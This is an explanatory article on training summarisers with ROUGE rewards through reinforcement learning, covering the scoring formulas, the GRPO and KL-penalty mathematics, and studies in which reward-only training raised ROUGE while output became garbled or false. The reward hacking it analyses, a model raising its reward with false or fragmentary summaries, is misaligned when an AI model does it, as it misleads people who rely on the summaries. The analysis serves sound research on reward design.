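# ROUGE as a reinforcement-learning reward in summarisation, and why word overlap can diverge from similarity of meaning

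## What are ROUGE and BERTScore, and how can a score train a summariser?

Automatic summarisation uses a computer to condense a document into a short text that keeps its main points. Researchers usually test a summariser by comparing its output with reference summaries, which people have written for the same documents. ROUGE, a family of scores in wide use since 2004, counts the words and phrases that the model's summary shares with the reference. Since about 2015, researchers have also used ROUGE to train summarisers through reinforcement learning. The model writes summaries, each summary is given a reward based on its ROUGE score, and training makes summaries with higher rewards more likely. A model trained this way generally gets better at ROUGE, but its summaries may not come closer in meaning to the references, since two texts can contradict each other while sharing most of their words,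 or say the same thing in different words. BERTScore, a newer score that uses a neural network to compare words, is one common way to check whether the meaning is closer.

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, distinguish two types of summariser. Extractive systems copy parts of the document, while abstractive systems generate new phrases and may use words that the document does not contain. An abstractive system has much more freedom to fit its wording to a score because it chooses every word, rather than only which passages to keep. The reference summaries in CNN/Daily Mail, a collection of news articles on which much of this research relies, resemble their articles in wording, while those in a similar New York Times collection paraphrase more. In the version of CNN/Daily Mail that Paulus and colleagues prepared, articles averaged 632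 tokens (words or pieces of words) and summaries averaged 53.

### How ROUGE counts shared words

Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE, short for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation, in 2004. Its basic unit is the n-gram, a run of *n* consecutive words. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. *Sentiment-Aware Extractive and Abstractive Summarization for Unstructured Text Mining* (2025) gives the recall form as

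$$\text{ROUGE-N}_{\text{recall}} = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\left(c_g^{(s)}, c_g^{(r)}\right)}{\sum_{g} c_g^{(r)}}$$

where *g* runs over the n-grams of the reference, and $c_g^{(s)}$ and $c_g^{(r)}$ are the numbers of times that *g* occurs in the model's summary and in the reference. Recall is thus the share of the reference's n-grams that the summary recovers. Precision has the same numerator, divided by the number of n-grams in the model's summary. F1 combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only when both are high.

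The minimum in the numerator "clips" the counts. Suppose the reference is "the council closed the old bridge" and a model writes "the the the the the". All five words occur in the reference, so precision would be 5/5 without clipping. But the reference has only two instances of "the", so the clipped count is 2 and precision is 2/5.

ROUGE-L drops the fixed *n*. It takes the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of the reference for recall or of the model's summary for precision. Here are two sensible summaries of five words each, scored against the same six-word reference:

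| Model's summary | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the council shut the bridge | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| the bridge the council shut | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

Both summaries share four words with the reference ("the" twice, "council" and "bridge"), so each has a ROUGE-1 recall of 4/6, precision of 4/5 and F1 of 0.73. Their ROUGE-2 scores are also equal, because each shares one word pair with the reference, "the council", out of five pairs in the reference and four in the summary. Only ROUGE-L differs, because the first summary has all four shared words in the reference's order and the second has at most two.

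"A ROUGE reward" can therefore mean several things. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) uses ROUGE-2 recall. *LexLattice* (2026) averages the F1 forms of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and a summary-level variant of ROUGE-L. The choice matters in training because adding words to a summary never lowers recall, whereas each unmatched word lowers F1. Papers usually multiply the scores by 100, so 0.73 appears as 73.

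### How BERTScore compares words by their embeddings

In the example, "shut" received no credit, although it means the same there as "closed". *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) introduced a score designed to give credit in such cases. The paper illustrates the problem with the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU and METEOR, two older machine-translation scores, rate "people like visiting places abroad" above the correct paraphrase, "consumers prefer imported cars". ROUGE-1 also ranks them wrongly, with an F1 of 0.44 for the sentence about travel and 0.25 for the paraphrase.

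BERTScore first passes each text through a pretrained language network such as BERT, which turns every token into an embedding, a long vector of numbers. The embeddings are contextual, meaning that a word's vector depends on the words around it. For English, Zhang and colleagues used RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer relative of BERT, and chose which layer to take the vectors from by testing on earlier translation data.

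The next step compares every token $x_i$ of the reference with every token $\hat{x}_j$ of the model's summary by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$\cos(x_i, \hat{x}_j) = \frac{\mathbf{x}_i^\top \hat{\mathbf{x}}_j}{\lVert\mathbf{x}_i\rVert\,\lVert\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j\rVert}$$

Each token then takes its most similar counterpart in the other text. Averaging over the reference's tokens gives recall, and averaging over the summary's tokens gives precision:

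$$R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \max_{j}\, s_{ij}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{j=1}^{l} \max_{i}\, s_{ij}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity just defined, *k* is the number of tokens in the reference and *l* the number in the model's summary.

F1 combines them as before. BERTScore uses "greedy" matching, which matches each token to its closest counterpart even if another token already has the same match, so it has no equivalent of ROUGE's clipping.

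Some made-up similarities for "the council shut the bridge" illustrate the effect. Suppose the four repeated words match at 0.95 each, "closed" matches "shut" at 0.85, and "old", which has no real counterpart, matches its nearest neighbour at 0.60. Recall is then 5.25/6, or 0.875, precision is 4.65/5, or 0.93, and F1 is 0.90. The synonym lowers the score only slightly, and so does the missing adjective. This leniency is convenient, but it is also a reason for caution, because a word with no counterpart still adds 0.60 to the recall total.

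Two refinements are optional. The first gives rare words more weight, on the ground that they tend to say more about a sentence than common ones. The weight of a token *w* is its inverse document frequency,

$$\text{idf}(w) = -\log \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{I}\left[w \in x^{(i)}\right]$$

where *M* is the number of reference texts in the test set and the sum counts those that contain *w*. Weighted recall multiplies each token's best similarity by its idf and divides by the total idf.

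The second refinement rescales the scores, because cosines can run from −1 to 1 but BERTScores crowd into a much narrower range. Zhang and colleagues averaged the scores of a million randomly paired sentences to get a baseline *b*, then rescaled recall, *R*, to $(R - b)/(1 - b)$, and used the same formula for precision and F1. If *b* were 0.80, a raw score of 0.90 would become 0.50, and a rise from 0.90 to 0.91 would become a rise of 0.05. Rescaling changes the size of the gap between two systems but not which ranks higher, so a one-point difference in raw BERTScore is not comparable to a one-point difference in ROUGE. In the original tests, BERTScore tracked human judgement better than competing metrics, but those tests covered machine translation and image captioning, not summarisation.

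### Why researchers turned to reinforcement learning

A neural summariser normally starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to predict the reference summary word by word. For a document *x* and a reference $y^* = (y^*_1, \dots, y^*_T)$, training minimises

$$L_{\text{ml}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta\left(y^*_t \mid y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{t-1}, x\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, which is the model treated as a probability distribution over summaries, with adjustable parameters θ. During training, the model receives the correct preceding words from the reference at every step. When it generates its own summary, it has to continue from what it has already written, including any mistakes, which it wasn't trained to do. Ranzato and colleagues called this mismatch exposure bias and argued that it makes errors accumulate.

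They also objected that the loss scores one word at a time, while ROUGE scores the finished summary. Paulus and colleagues add that a document has many valid summaries, which differ in wording or sentence order, and that ROUGE allows for some of this variation, while the word-by-word loss allows for none.

ROUGE cannot simply replace the loss in ordinary training by gradient descent. Gradient descent needs the slope of the loss, which is how much the loss changes when a parameter changes very slightly. Such a slight change usually leaves the model's most likely words the same, so the ROUGE score stays the same too. Occasionally a word changes and the score jumps. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so it gives the optimiser no direction in which to adjust the parameters.

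### From a score to a change in the model

Reinforcement learning gets round the difficulty by working with the average reward over all the summaries that the model might write, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(y)]$. The reward *r(y)* of a given summary is a fixed number, but the summary's probability varies smoothly with θ. Since $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the gradient of the average is

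$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

This is the policy gradient. REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm built on it, samples a summary, scores it, and raises its log-probability in proportion to the score. No step differentiates the score, so any score can serve as the reward. Training on the model's own output also removes exposure bias.

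The log-probability of a summary is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, which all share the same reward. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that methods without a separate network for estimating value assign the same number to every token of an output. If a summary scores well because it contains one phrase from the reference, the update also reinforces the words around that phrase.

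ROUGE is never negative, so plain REINFORCE would push up every sampled summary, good or bad, by differing amounts. The estimate is correct on average but very noisy. The cure is to subtract a baseline *b* and use *r(y) − b*, the advantage. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, give the short proof that this leaves the expected gradient alone, provided that *b* does not depend on the sample:

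$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right] = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Their choice of baseline gave self-critical training its name. The model produces one output $y^s$ by random sampling and another, $\hat{y}$, greedily, by taking the most probable word at each step. The greedy output's score is the baseline. Paulus and colleagues applied the method to summaries, minimising

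$$L_{\text{rl}} = \left(r(\hat{y}) - r(y^s)\right)\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta\left(y^s_t \mid y^s_1, \dots, y^s_{t-1}, x\right)$$

If the greedy summary has a ROUGE score of 0.40 and the sampled summary has 0.45, the advantage is +0.05 and training makes the sampled summary more likely. If the sampled summary has 0.33 instead, the advantage is −0.07 and training makes it less likely.

Most current work uses group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. GRPO samples a group of *G* outputs for the same input and compares each reward with the group's mean and spread:

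$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of output *i*, $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Four summaries with ROUGE scores of 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.55 have a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.094, so their advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. Four summaries scoring 0.390, 0.395, 0.400 and 0.415 get the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation gives a trivial difference in overlap as much weight in training as a large one. Lambert describes the resulting bias towards inputs whose outputs score alike, and a variant called Dr. GRPO that leaves out the division. Without the division, the advantage is proportional to the difference between a sample's reward and the average reward of the other samples (the "leave-one-out" baseline).

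The advantages enter an objective that also limits how far the model can move:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big\{\min\left(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)A_i\right) - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right]\Big\}\right]$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version that produced the samples. Once an update has moved a token's probability far enough in the desired direction, past 1 + ε or 1 − ε, the clipping stops any further push from that batch. (This clipping has nothing to do with the clipped counts in ROUGE.)

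The last term is the KL penalty. For whole summaries, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours texts that the frozen model finds improbable. The coefficient β sets the price; *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, with 64 samples per question. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), typically takes the penalty out of the reward, token by token, whereas GRPO puts it in the training objective. In either place it discourages garbled text that happens to score well. It cannot tell a true summary from a false one if the frozen model finds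 both equally probable. Lambert also reports that KL penalties have become less common as training has moved towards tasks with checkable answers, and that many implementations switch them off.

### From MIXER to GRPO

Ranzato and colleagues were the first to train a neural summariser on ROUGE with REINFORCE at any scale. Starting from random parameters failed because the model had thousands of words to choose from at each step and almost never produced a summary worth reinforcing. Their algorithm, MIXER, began with supervised training, then used REINFORCE for the last two or three words of each output, then for a few more, until it covered the whole sequence. On news headlines, ROUGE-2 rose from 13.01 under supervised training to 16.22. Although BLEU also counts n-grams, the model trained on ROUGE scored 5.80 on it, compared with 8.16 for the supervised model and 9.32 for a model trained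 on BLEU.

Self-critical training used the reward of the model's greedy output as its baseline, so it did not have to learn one as MIXER did. Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, named ROUGE as the usual target when the method was applied to summaries, and proposed a baseline that worked better than the greedy output. *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning* (2024) used the mean reward of several sampled captions as its baseline, which gives GRPO's advantage without the division by the standard deviation. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, describes how rewards moved from overlap scores to scores of semantic similarity, and then to reward models trained on human preferences, which Stiennon and colleagues combined with PPO for summarisation in 2020. According to Gehrmann, the semantic scores greatly reduced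 reward hacking, which is raising a reward without improving what it was meant to measure.

GRPO does not need the additional value network that PPO uses. As *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) points out, it can also learn from graded scores as well as right-or-wrong judgements, so it suits summarisation. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) uses GRPO with a reward that is a weighted sum of a topic score and a length score. The reward in *SUMONE* (2026) does not use a reference summary. A second model tries to reconstruct hidden passages of the original text, a language model judges the result, and the reward penalises long summaries. Overlap rewards are still in use. *LexLattice* trains an extractive summariser on ROUGE with four samples per document and a leave-one-out baseline,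 and *Beyond Overlap Metrics* (2026) uses GRPO to train dialogue summarisers on BERTScore alone and on BERTScore together with ROUGE.

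## Why does an overlap reward favour the reference's own words?

ROUGE gives a summary credit for each word that it has in common with the reference, and none for a different word with the same meaning. Suppose that an article reports job losses and its reference summary is "the company cut 500 jobs". A model in training with GRPO samples four summaries:

- A: "the firm laid off 500 workers"
- B: "the company added 500 jobs"
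- C: "500 jobs were cut by the company"
- D: "the company cut jobs"

A and C mean the same as the reference. D is true but leaves out the number, and B is false. The table gives each sentence's F1 scores and the advantage GRPO would compute with ROUGE-L as the reward.

| Sample | True? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Advantage (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the firm laid off 500 workers | yes | 0.364 | 0.000 | 0.364 | −0.93 |
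| B: the company added 500 jobs | no | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.800 | +0.81 |
| C: 500 jobs were cut by the company | yes | 0.833 | 0.400 | 0.333 | −1.05 |
| D: the company cut jobs | yes | 0.889 | 0.571 | 0.889 | +1.17 |

The four ROUGE-L scores have a mean of 0.5965 and a standard deviation of 0.2502, so B's advantage is (0.8000 − 0.5965)/0.2502, or +0.81. (This is the population standard deviation, which divides by four. Dividing by three would shrink every advantage by 13% and leave the signs alone.)

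The update therefore makes the false sentence more likely and two accurate paraphrases less likely. B differs from the reference in one word out of five, and ROUGE deducts no more for that word than for any other, although the change reverses the meaning. A replaces "company", "cut" and "jobs" with equivalents and keeps only "the" and "500". C contains all five of the reference's words, but at most two of them are in the same order as in the reference.

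Whether C scores higher than B, the false sentence, depends on the version of ROUGE. ROUGE-1 ignores word order and scores C slightly higher, at 0.833 to B's 0.800. ROUGE-2 scores B higher, as does the average of the three scores, which *LexLattice* uses as its reward (0.70 for B and 0.52 for C). A scores lower than B on every version.

The policy writes one word at a time, and B and D both begin with "the company", so reinforcing them makes that opening more likely than "the firm" or "500 jobs". At the next word, reinforcing D favours "cut" with a weight of 1.17, and reinforcing B favours "added" with a weight of 0.81. If the two verbs were equally likely before, "cut" gains a little on "added", so the update does not teach the model to write "added". The false sentence, B, still becomes more likely overall because its opening gains more than its verb loses.

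ROUGE-L takes account of word order, which helps it penalise summaries that rearrange the reference's words into a different meaning. In *ROUGE*, Lin took "police killed the gunman" as a reference and compared "police kill the gunman" with "the gunman kill police". ROUGE-L gives the first 0.75 and the second, which reverses killer and victim, 0.50. But it gives only 0.40 to "the gunman was killed by police", which means the same as the reference. ROUGE-L cannot distinguish a change of order that alters the meaning from one where the grammar preserves it.

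### The likeliest word earns the most

Four hand-picked sentences prove little by themselves, but the preference for the reference's wording is general. Suppose that half of all reference writers would use "cut" for this event, a quarter "axed" and a quarter "shed", and that they would agree on every other word. If the policy uses the three verbs with probabilities $q_{\text{cut}}$, $q_{\text{axed}}$ and $q_{\text{shed}}$, its chance of matching the writer's verb is

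$$0.5\,q_{\text{cut}} + 0.25\,q_{\text{axed}} + 0.25\,q_{\text{shed}}$$

The chance of matching the reference's verb is highest, at 0.5, when the policy always uses "cut". A policy that varied its verbs exactly as the writers do would match with a probability of only 0.375. The verb is one word in five, so the expected ROUGE-1 scores are 0.900 and 0.875. The gap is small, but no other part of the reward favours varying the verb.

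Supervised fine-tuning has a different optimum. Its loss for the verb is, on average,

$$-\left(0.5\log q_{\text{cut}} + 0.25\log q_{\text{axed}} + 0.25\log q_{\text{shed}}\right)$$

which is lowest when the policy's probabilities equal the writers' own proportions. A switch from this loss to an overlap reward thus changes the target from the writers' whole range of wording to their single most common choice. It would do so even if "cut" led the other two verbs by only 34% to 33%.

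A model that always says "cut" has lost some variety and no accuracy. The trouble starts when the words most likely to match are not the words that best convey the article. For ROUGE-1 there is an exact rule. Let *m* be the number of matched words and *s* the combined length of summary and reference, so that F1 is 2*m*/*s*. Adding a word that has probability *p* of producing a new match raises the expected score if

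$$\frac{2(m+p)}{s+1} > \frac{2m}{s}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{m}{s} = \frac{\text{F1}}{2}$$

At a ROUGE-1 of 0.40, then, adding any word with more than a 20% chance of being in the reference raises the expected score. Accuracy matters only to the extent that it makes a match more likely. Adding an important detail that one writer in ten would mention lowers the expected score, while adding a "the" that is likely to match raises it. Extra words never lower recall, so with a recall reward the threshold is zero.

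The policy generates its summary from the article, without access to the reference. Where reference writers borrow the article's phrases, as they often do in CNN/Daily Mail, a copied phrase is more likely than a paraphrase to match the reference. Schluter (2017), in *The limits of automatic summarisation according to ROUGE*, tested how high copying could score. On 30 sets of news articles from DUC 2004, a summarisation contest, an algorithm selected whole sentences from the articles to maximise ROUGE-1 against the references, and reached 50.5. The human summaries, each scored against the other three for the same articles, averaged 39.9. When the algorithm maximised ROUGE-2 instead, it reached 19.6, and the human summaries averaged 9.4.

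No real summariser could match the algorithm, which saw the references while choosing sentences and could let the length limit cut off its last one. Even so, a gap of more than ten points means that copying the right sentences can score higher on ROUGE than a good summary that a person writes in their own words.

### How far does training tilt towards the false sentence?

The KL penalty restrains all this by charging the policy for moving away from its starting model. Suppose that training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. Setting the derivative for each summary's probability to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to one, gives the best possible policy:

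$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where *Z(x)* is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. For sentences A and B the constant cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(B)}{\pi^*(A)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} \times \exp\left(\frac{0.800 - 0.364}{\beta}\right)$$

With β = 0.1 the last factor is about 78. If the starting model assigns the two sentences equal probability, the optimal policy produces the false one about 78 times as often as the true one. For the optimal policy to produce them equally often, the starting model would have to make the true sentence about 78 times as likely as the false one. With β = 1 the factor is only 1.5, but a penalty that heavy also prevents most of the improvement that training was meant to produce.

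GRPO does not have quite this optimum. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, derived the policies at which GRPO comes to rest, leaving aside its clipping of probability ratios. Because the advantages in a group sum to zero, their condition simplifies to

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{1 - a(y)/\beta}$$

where *a(y)* is the advantage that *y* would get on average in a group sampled from the final policy. Two features of GRPO account for the new form. It divides rewards by their standard deviation, and it uses an unusual penalty. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence from each sampled token as $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta - \log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta) - 1$. Vojnovic and Yun show that this has the right average value when the samples come from the current policy, but that its gradient is that of the divergence measured in the opposite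 direction, from the starting model to the policy.

Their formulas for a choice between two answers apply directly to a policy that can write only A or B. With β = 0.1, the false sentence ends up with these probabilities:

| Starting probability of B | Average reward with KL penalty | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.7% | 95.2% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 44.2% | 90.1% | 99.0% |

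The bottom row is more worrying because even a starting model that almost always wrote the true sentence would give GRPO little protection at this setting. With only two sentences to choose between, dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the reward gap, so only the ranking matters. A true sentence with a ROUGE-L of 0.79 would lose to B as heavily as A does with 0.364. These are end points, though, and a real run may stop well short of them.

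### One reference stands in for many

A true paraphrase scores lower in these calculations because the reward compares it with one writer's wording. Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, point out that an excellent summary may share very few words with its reference, and that the choice of score matters more when the score is also used to train the model. *References Matter* (2025) notes that most summarisation datasets nevertheless have one reference per document.

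That paper measured how much people differ by scoring human summaries against other people's summaries of the same document. The average ROUGE-L was 28.5, 27.5 and 24.9 out of 100 on three datasets. On SummEval, which has eleven human summaries for each of 100 news articles, the ROUGE-1 scores of the human summaries for a single article spanned about 35 points on average, while those of the summarisation systems' outputs spanned less than 20. By this measure, who wrote the reference can affect a score more than whether the system is weak or strong.

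Extra references help, but how much depends on how one combines them. Suppose that a second writer had produced sentence A word for word. The ROUGE-L scores would be:

| Sample | First reference | Second reference | Higher of the two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the firm laid off 500 workers | 0.364 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.682 |
| B: the company added 500 jobs | 0.800 | 0.364 | 0.800 | 0.582 |
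| C: 500 jobs were cut by the company | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.333 | 0.244 |
| D: the company cut jobs | 0.889 | 0.200 | 0.889 | 0.544 |

A now comes first under either rule, but the false sentence still has a positive advantage of +0.18 with the higher score and +0.42 with the average. C stays last and would need a third reference in C's word order to move up. With the second reference alone, the false sentence would beat both C and D, simply because it has "the" and "500" in the right places.

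Lin takes the highest score over the references, while Schluter describes averaging as standard practice. Averaging makes the reward less noisy but doesn't reduce the bias against the rarer word, because the expected credit stays at 0.5 for "cut" and 0.25 for "axed" however many references there are. Under the highest-score rule, a verb earns credit if it occurs in at least one reference. The chance of that is 97% for "cut" and 76% for "axed" with five references, and 99.9% and 94% with ten. The bias towards the most common word fades, but only with far more references than datasets usually provide.

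Schluter showed that averaging also makes a perfect score impossible unless all the references contain exactly the same n-grams. In one DUC 2004 set, a single reference had around 60 different word stems and the four together had 160, of which 136 could count only as partial matches. Lin welcomed the extra weight that pooled references give to words that several writers use, since people normally prefer a summary close to the consensus. That weighting is reasonable for ranking finished summaries, but in training it gives the model an incentive to use the consensus wording.

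The evidence from evaluation is likewise mixed. *References Matter* found that ROUGE, taking the highest score across references, needed five to ten references on SummEval to rank systems as consistently as BERTScore did with one. BERTScore was itself unstable on GUMSum, which covers twelve genres, although that test ranked only four systems. Lin found that using three references instead of one raised the correlation between ROUGE-2 and human judgement from 0.84 to 0.87 on news summaries of about 100 words, but that extra references brought no gain on ten-word summaries.

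A single reference may also be poor. *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (2024) replaced more and more references with three random sentences from the source document, and found that ROUGE-1 was sensitive to these replacements. A model trained on such references would be rewarded for resembling random sentences.

### Stemming, synonyms and word vectors

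An easier remedy is to loosen the definition of a match. Stemming does this by stripping word endings, so that "killed" matches "kill". It changes none of the four scores in the jobs example, because the paraphrases replace whole words rather than change their endings. Lin found that stemming made no difference to ROUGE's agreement with human judges on summaries of single news articles.

Synonym matching goes further. If a synonym list pairs "firm" with "company" and "workers" with "jobs", A's ROUGE-L rises from 0.364 to 0.727, which is still below the false sentence's 0.800. The list would also have to match the two words "laid off" with "cut", but a one-to-one matcher can only pair "laid" with "cut". *References Matter* found that METEOR, which matches both stems and synonyms, ranked systems consistently when given a single reference, and suggests using it where cost rules out a neural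 score. However, a score can rank systems consistently and still be wrong.

Ng and Abrecht (2015), in *Better Summarization Evaluation with Word Embeddings for ROUGE*, replaced ROUGE's exact matching with a comparison of word vectors. Their motivating example was "it is raining heavily" and "it is pouring", which mean the same although "pouring" matches nothing in the other phrase. Their version scores two words by the dot product of their vectors. The vectors come from a set of three million that Google had trained on news. To compare two-word phrases, it first multiplies the vectors of the words in each phrase, element by element.

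Ng and Abrecht tested the idea on summaries from 51 systems in a 2011 contest. Human assessors had checked how much of the important content each summary covered. For single words, the rank correlation with those assessments rose from 0.909 to 0.914, while the ordinary (Pearson) correlation fell from 0.966 to 0.949. The version for word pairs with gaps did worse than the ROUGE original on content. These differences are small, and the test was unlikely to show large ones, because most of the systems copied sentences and so rarely produced paraphrases that the vectors could match. Ng and Abrecht did not train a summariser on the new score. A softer match can also give credit to words that aren't synonyms, since "added" gets some credit against "cut" whenever the dot product of their vectors is positive.

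### When overlap and meaning rise together

None of this implies that raising ROUGE must lower similarity of meaning. A summary identical to the reference has the highest possible score on both, and a summary about the wrong event usually does badly on both. The outcome depends on how overlap and meaning vary together among the summaries that the policy actually samples. When the KL penalty is heavy (a large β), the optimal policy given earlier stays close to the starting model, and a simple approximation holds. If *m(y)* is any measure of meaning, then

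$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[m] \approx \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[m] + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(r, m)$$

The covariance is positive when summaries with more overlap tend to be closer in meaning. If *m* is 1 for a true sentence and 0 for a false one, its covariance with ROUGE-L across the four samples, taken as equally likely, is −0.05, so training reduces the share of true sentences. Replacing A with the reference's exact words and C with a second false sentence, "the firm hired 500 workers", raises the covariance to +0.09 and lowers the advantage of "the company added 500 jobs" from +0.81 to +0.12. Training with the same reward function then increases the share of true sentences.

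One practical case of this kind outside summarisation is *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which used GRPO with BLEU as the only reward to train models to follow general instructions. Qwen2.5-7B's average over four benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6, compared with 40.0 after supervised fine-tuning and 45.9 after GRPO with a learned reward model. One of the paper's examples suggests why overlap worked. When a user asked for the world's population in 2000 in two languages, the answer with the correct figure of 6.1 billion shared more n-grams with the reference than an answer with a wrong figure. A correct number is usually written the same way in every good answer. BLEU did poorly on mathematics, where equivalent expressions can look quite different.

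Chang and colleagues also chose favourable conditions. They trained on the 5,000 prompts for which the untrained model had the lowest BLEU scores, so many of its samples probably had faults that any sensible reward would penalise. A summariser that has already had supervised fine-tuning has fewer such faults to correct, and more of the variation among its samples may be in wording.

It may also produce fewer false sentences to reinforce. If B had a 1% chance of appearing in each sample, a group of four would include it about 4% of the time, and a group of 64 about 47% of the time. But even when no sentence in the group is false, the reward can favour one that loses part of the reference's meaning. Without B, ROUGE-L still scores "the company cut jobs", which omits the number, above both paraphrases that include it.

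## What happens to the quality of summaries trained on overlap rewards?

In 2017, Paulus and colleagues asked people to rate summaries from three versions of one model, and the version with the highest ROUGE-L came last. All three had the same supervised training on CNN/Daily Mail. One had no further training, another was then trained on a ROUGE-L reward alone, and the third on a mixture of that reward and the supervised loss. For 100 test articles, crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the article, the reference summary and the models' summaries side by side, without knowing which was which. Five workers rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, meaning how well it captured the important parts of the article.

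| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture of both | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on the reward alone raised ROUGE-L by 3.6 points but lowered readability scores by 2.6 marks. Relevance scores fell by 0.8, though the garbled writing may also have led the workers to rate the content lower.

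One of the test articles reports that the racing driver Jenson Button failed to start the Bahrain Grand Prix. The reward-only summary opens with two complete sentences, then breaks into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has" and ends with the single words "In" and "And". Its ROUGE-1 score is 50.0, compared with 41.6 for the supervised summary and 44.0 for the mixed one. It also falsely states that Button finished ahead of Nico Rosberg. The article says that Hamilton beat Rosberg, and the reference includes the words "finished ahead of", so the false claim's matching words counted towards the score. The other two summaries also contain factual errors, so this example cannot show that the reward made errors more common.

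The fragments are easier to explain, because the rule given earlier for ROUGE-1 also holds for ROUGE-L. An extra word raises the expected score if its chance of lengthening the match is more than half the current F1. At a ROUGE-L of 0.39 that threshold is just under 20%, which a stray "and" or "in" may well exceed whether or not it belongs to a sentence. When Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

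### Why the mixed loss became standard

Unlike ROUGE, the supervised loss carries information about how fluent text continues, so Paulus and colleagues combined the two:

$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma L_{\text{rl}} + (1-\gamma) L_{\text{ml}}$$

"A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization" sets γ to 0.9984, so each reference word has a weight of only 0.0016 in the loss. The reward part is multiplied by the advantage, the difference in ROUGE between a sampled summary and the greedy one, which is usually small. If ROUGE runs from 0 to 1 and the sampled summary scores 0.05 higher, each sampled word has a weight of about 0.05, roughly 30 times that of a reference word. But the reward gradient changes direction from sample to sample and much of it cancels out, while the supervised gradient always pulls towards the reference. That may be why such a small supervised share was enough to restore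 readability.

The model trained on the mixture scored 2.2 ROUGE-L points lower on CNN/Daily Mail than the model trained on the reward alone. On the New York Times articles the difference was only 0.2 points, although Paulus and colleagues did not collect human ratings there. A later paper, *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization* (2018), also used a mixed objective, which encouraged new wording as well as overlap. Li and colleagues used a mixed loss in 2019 when they trained on BERTScore.

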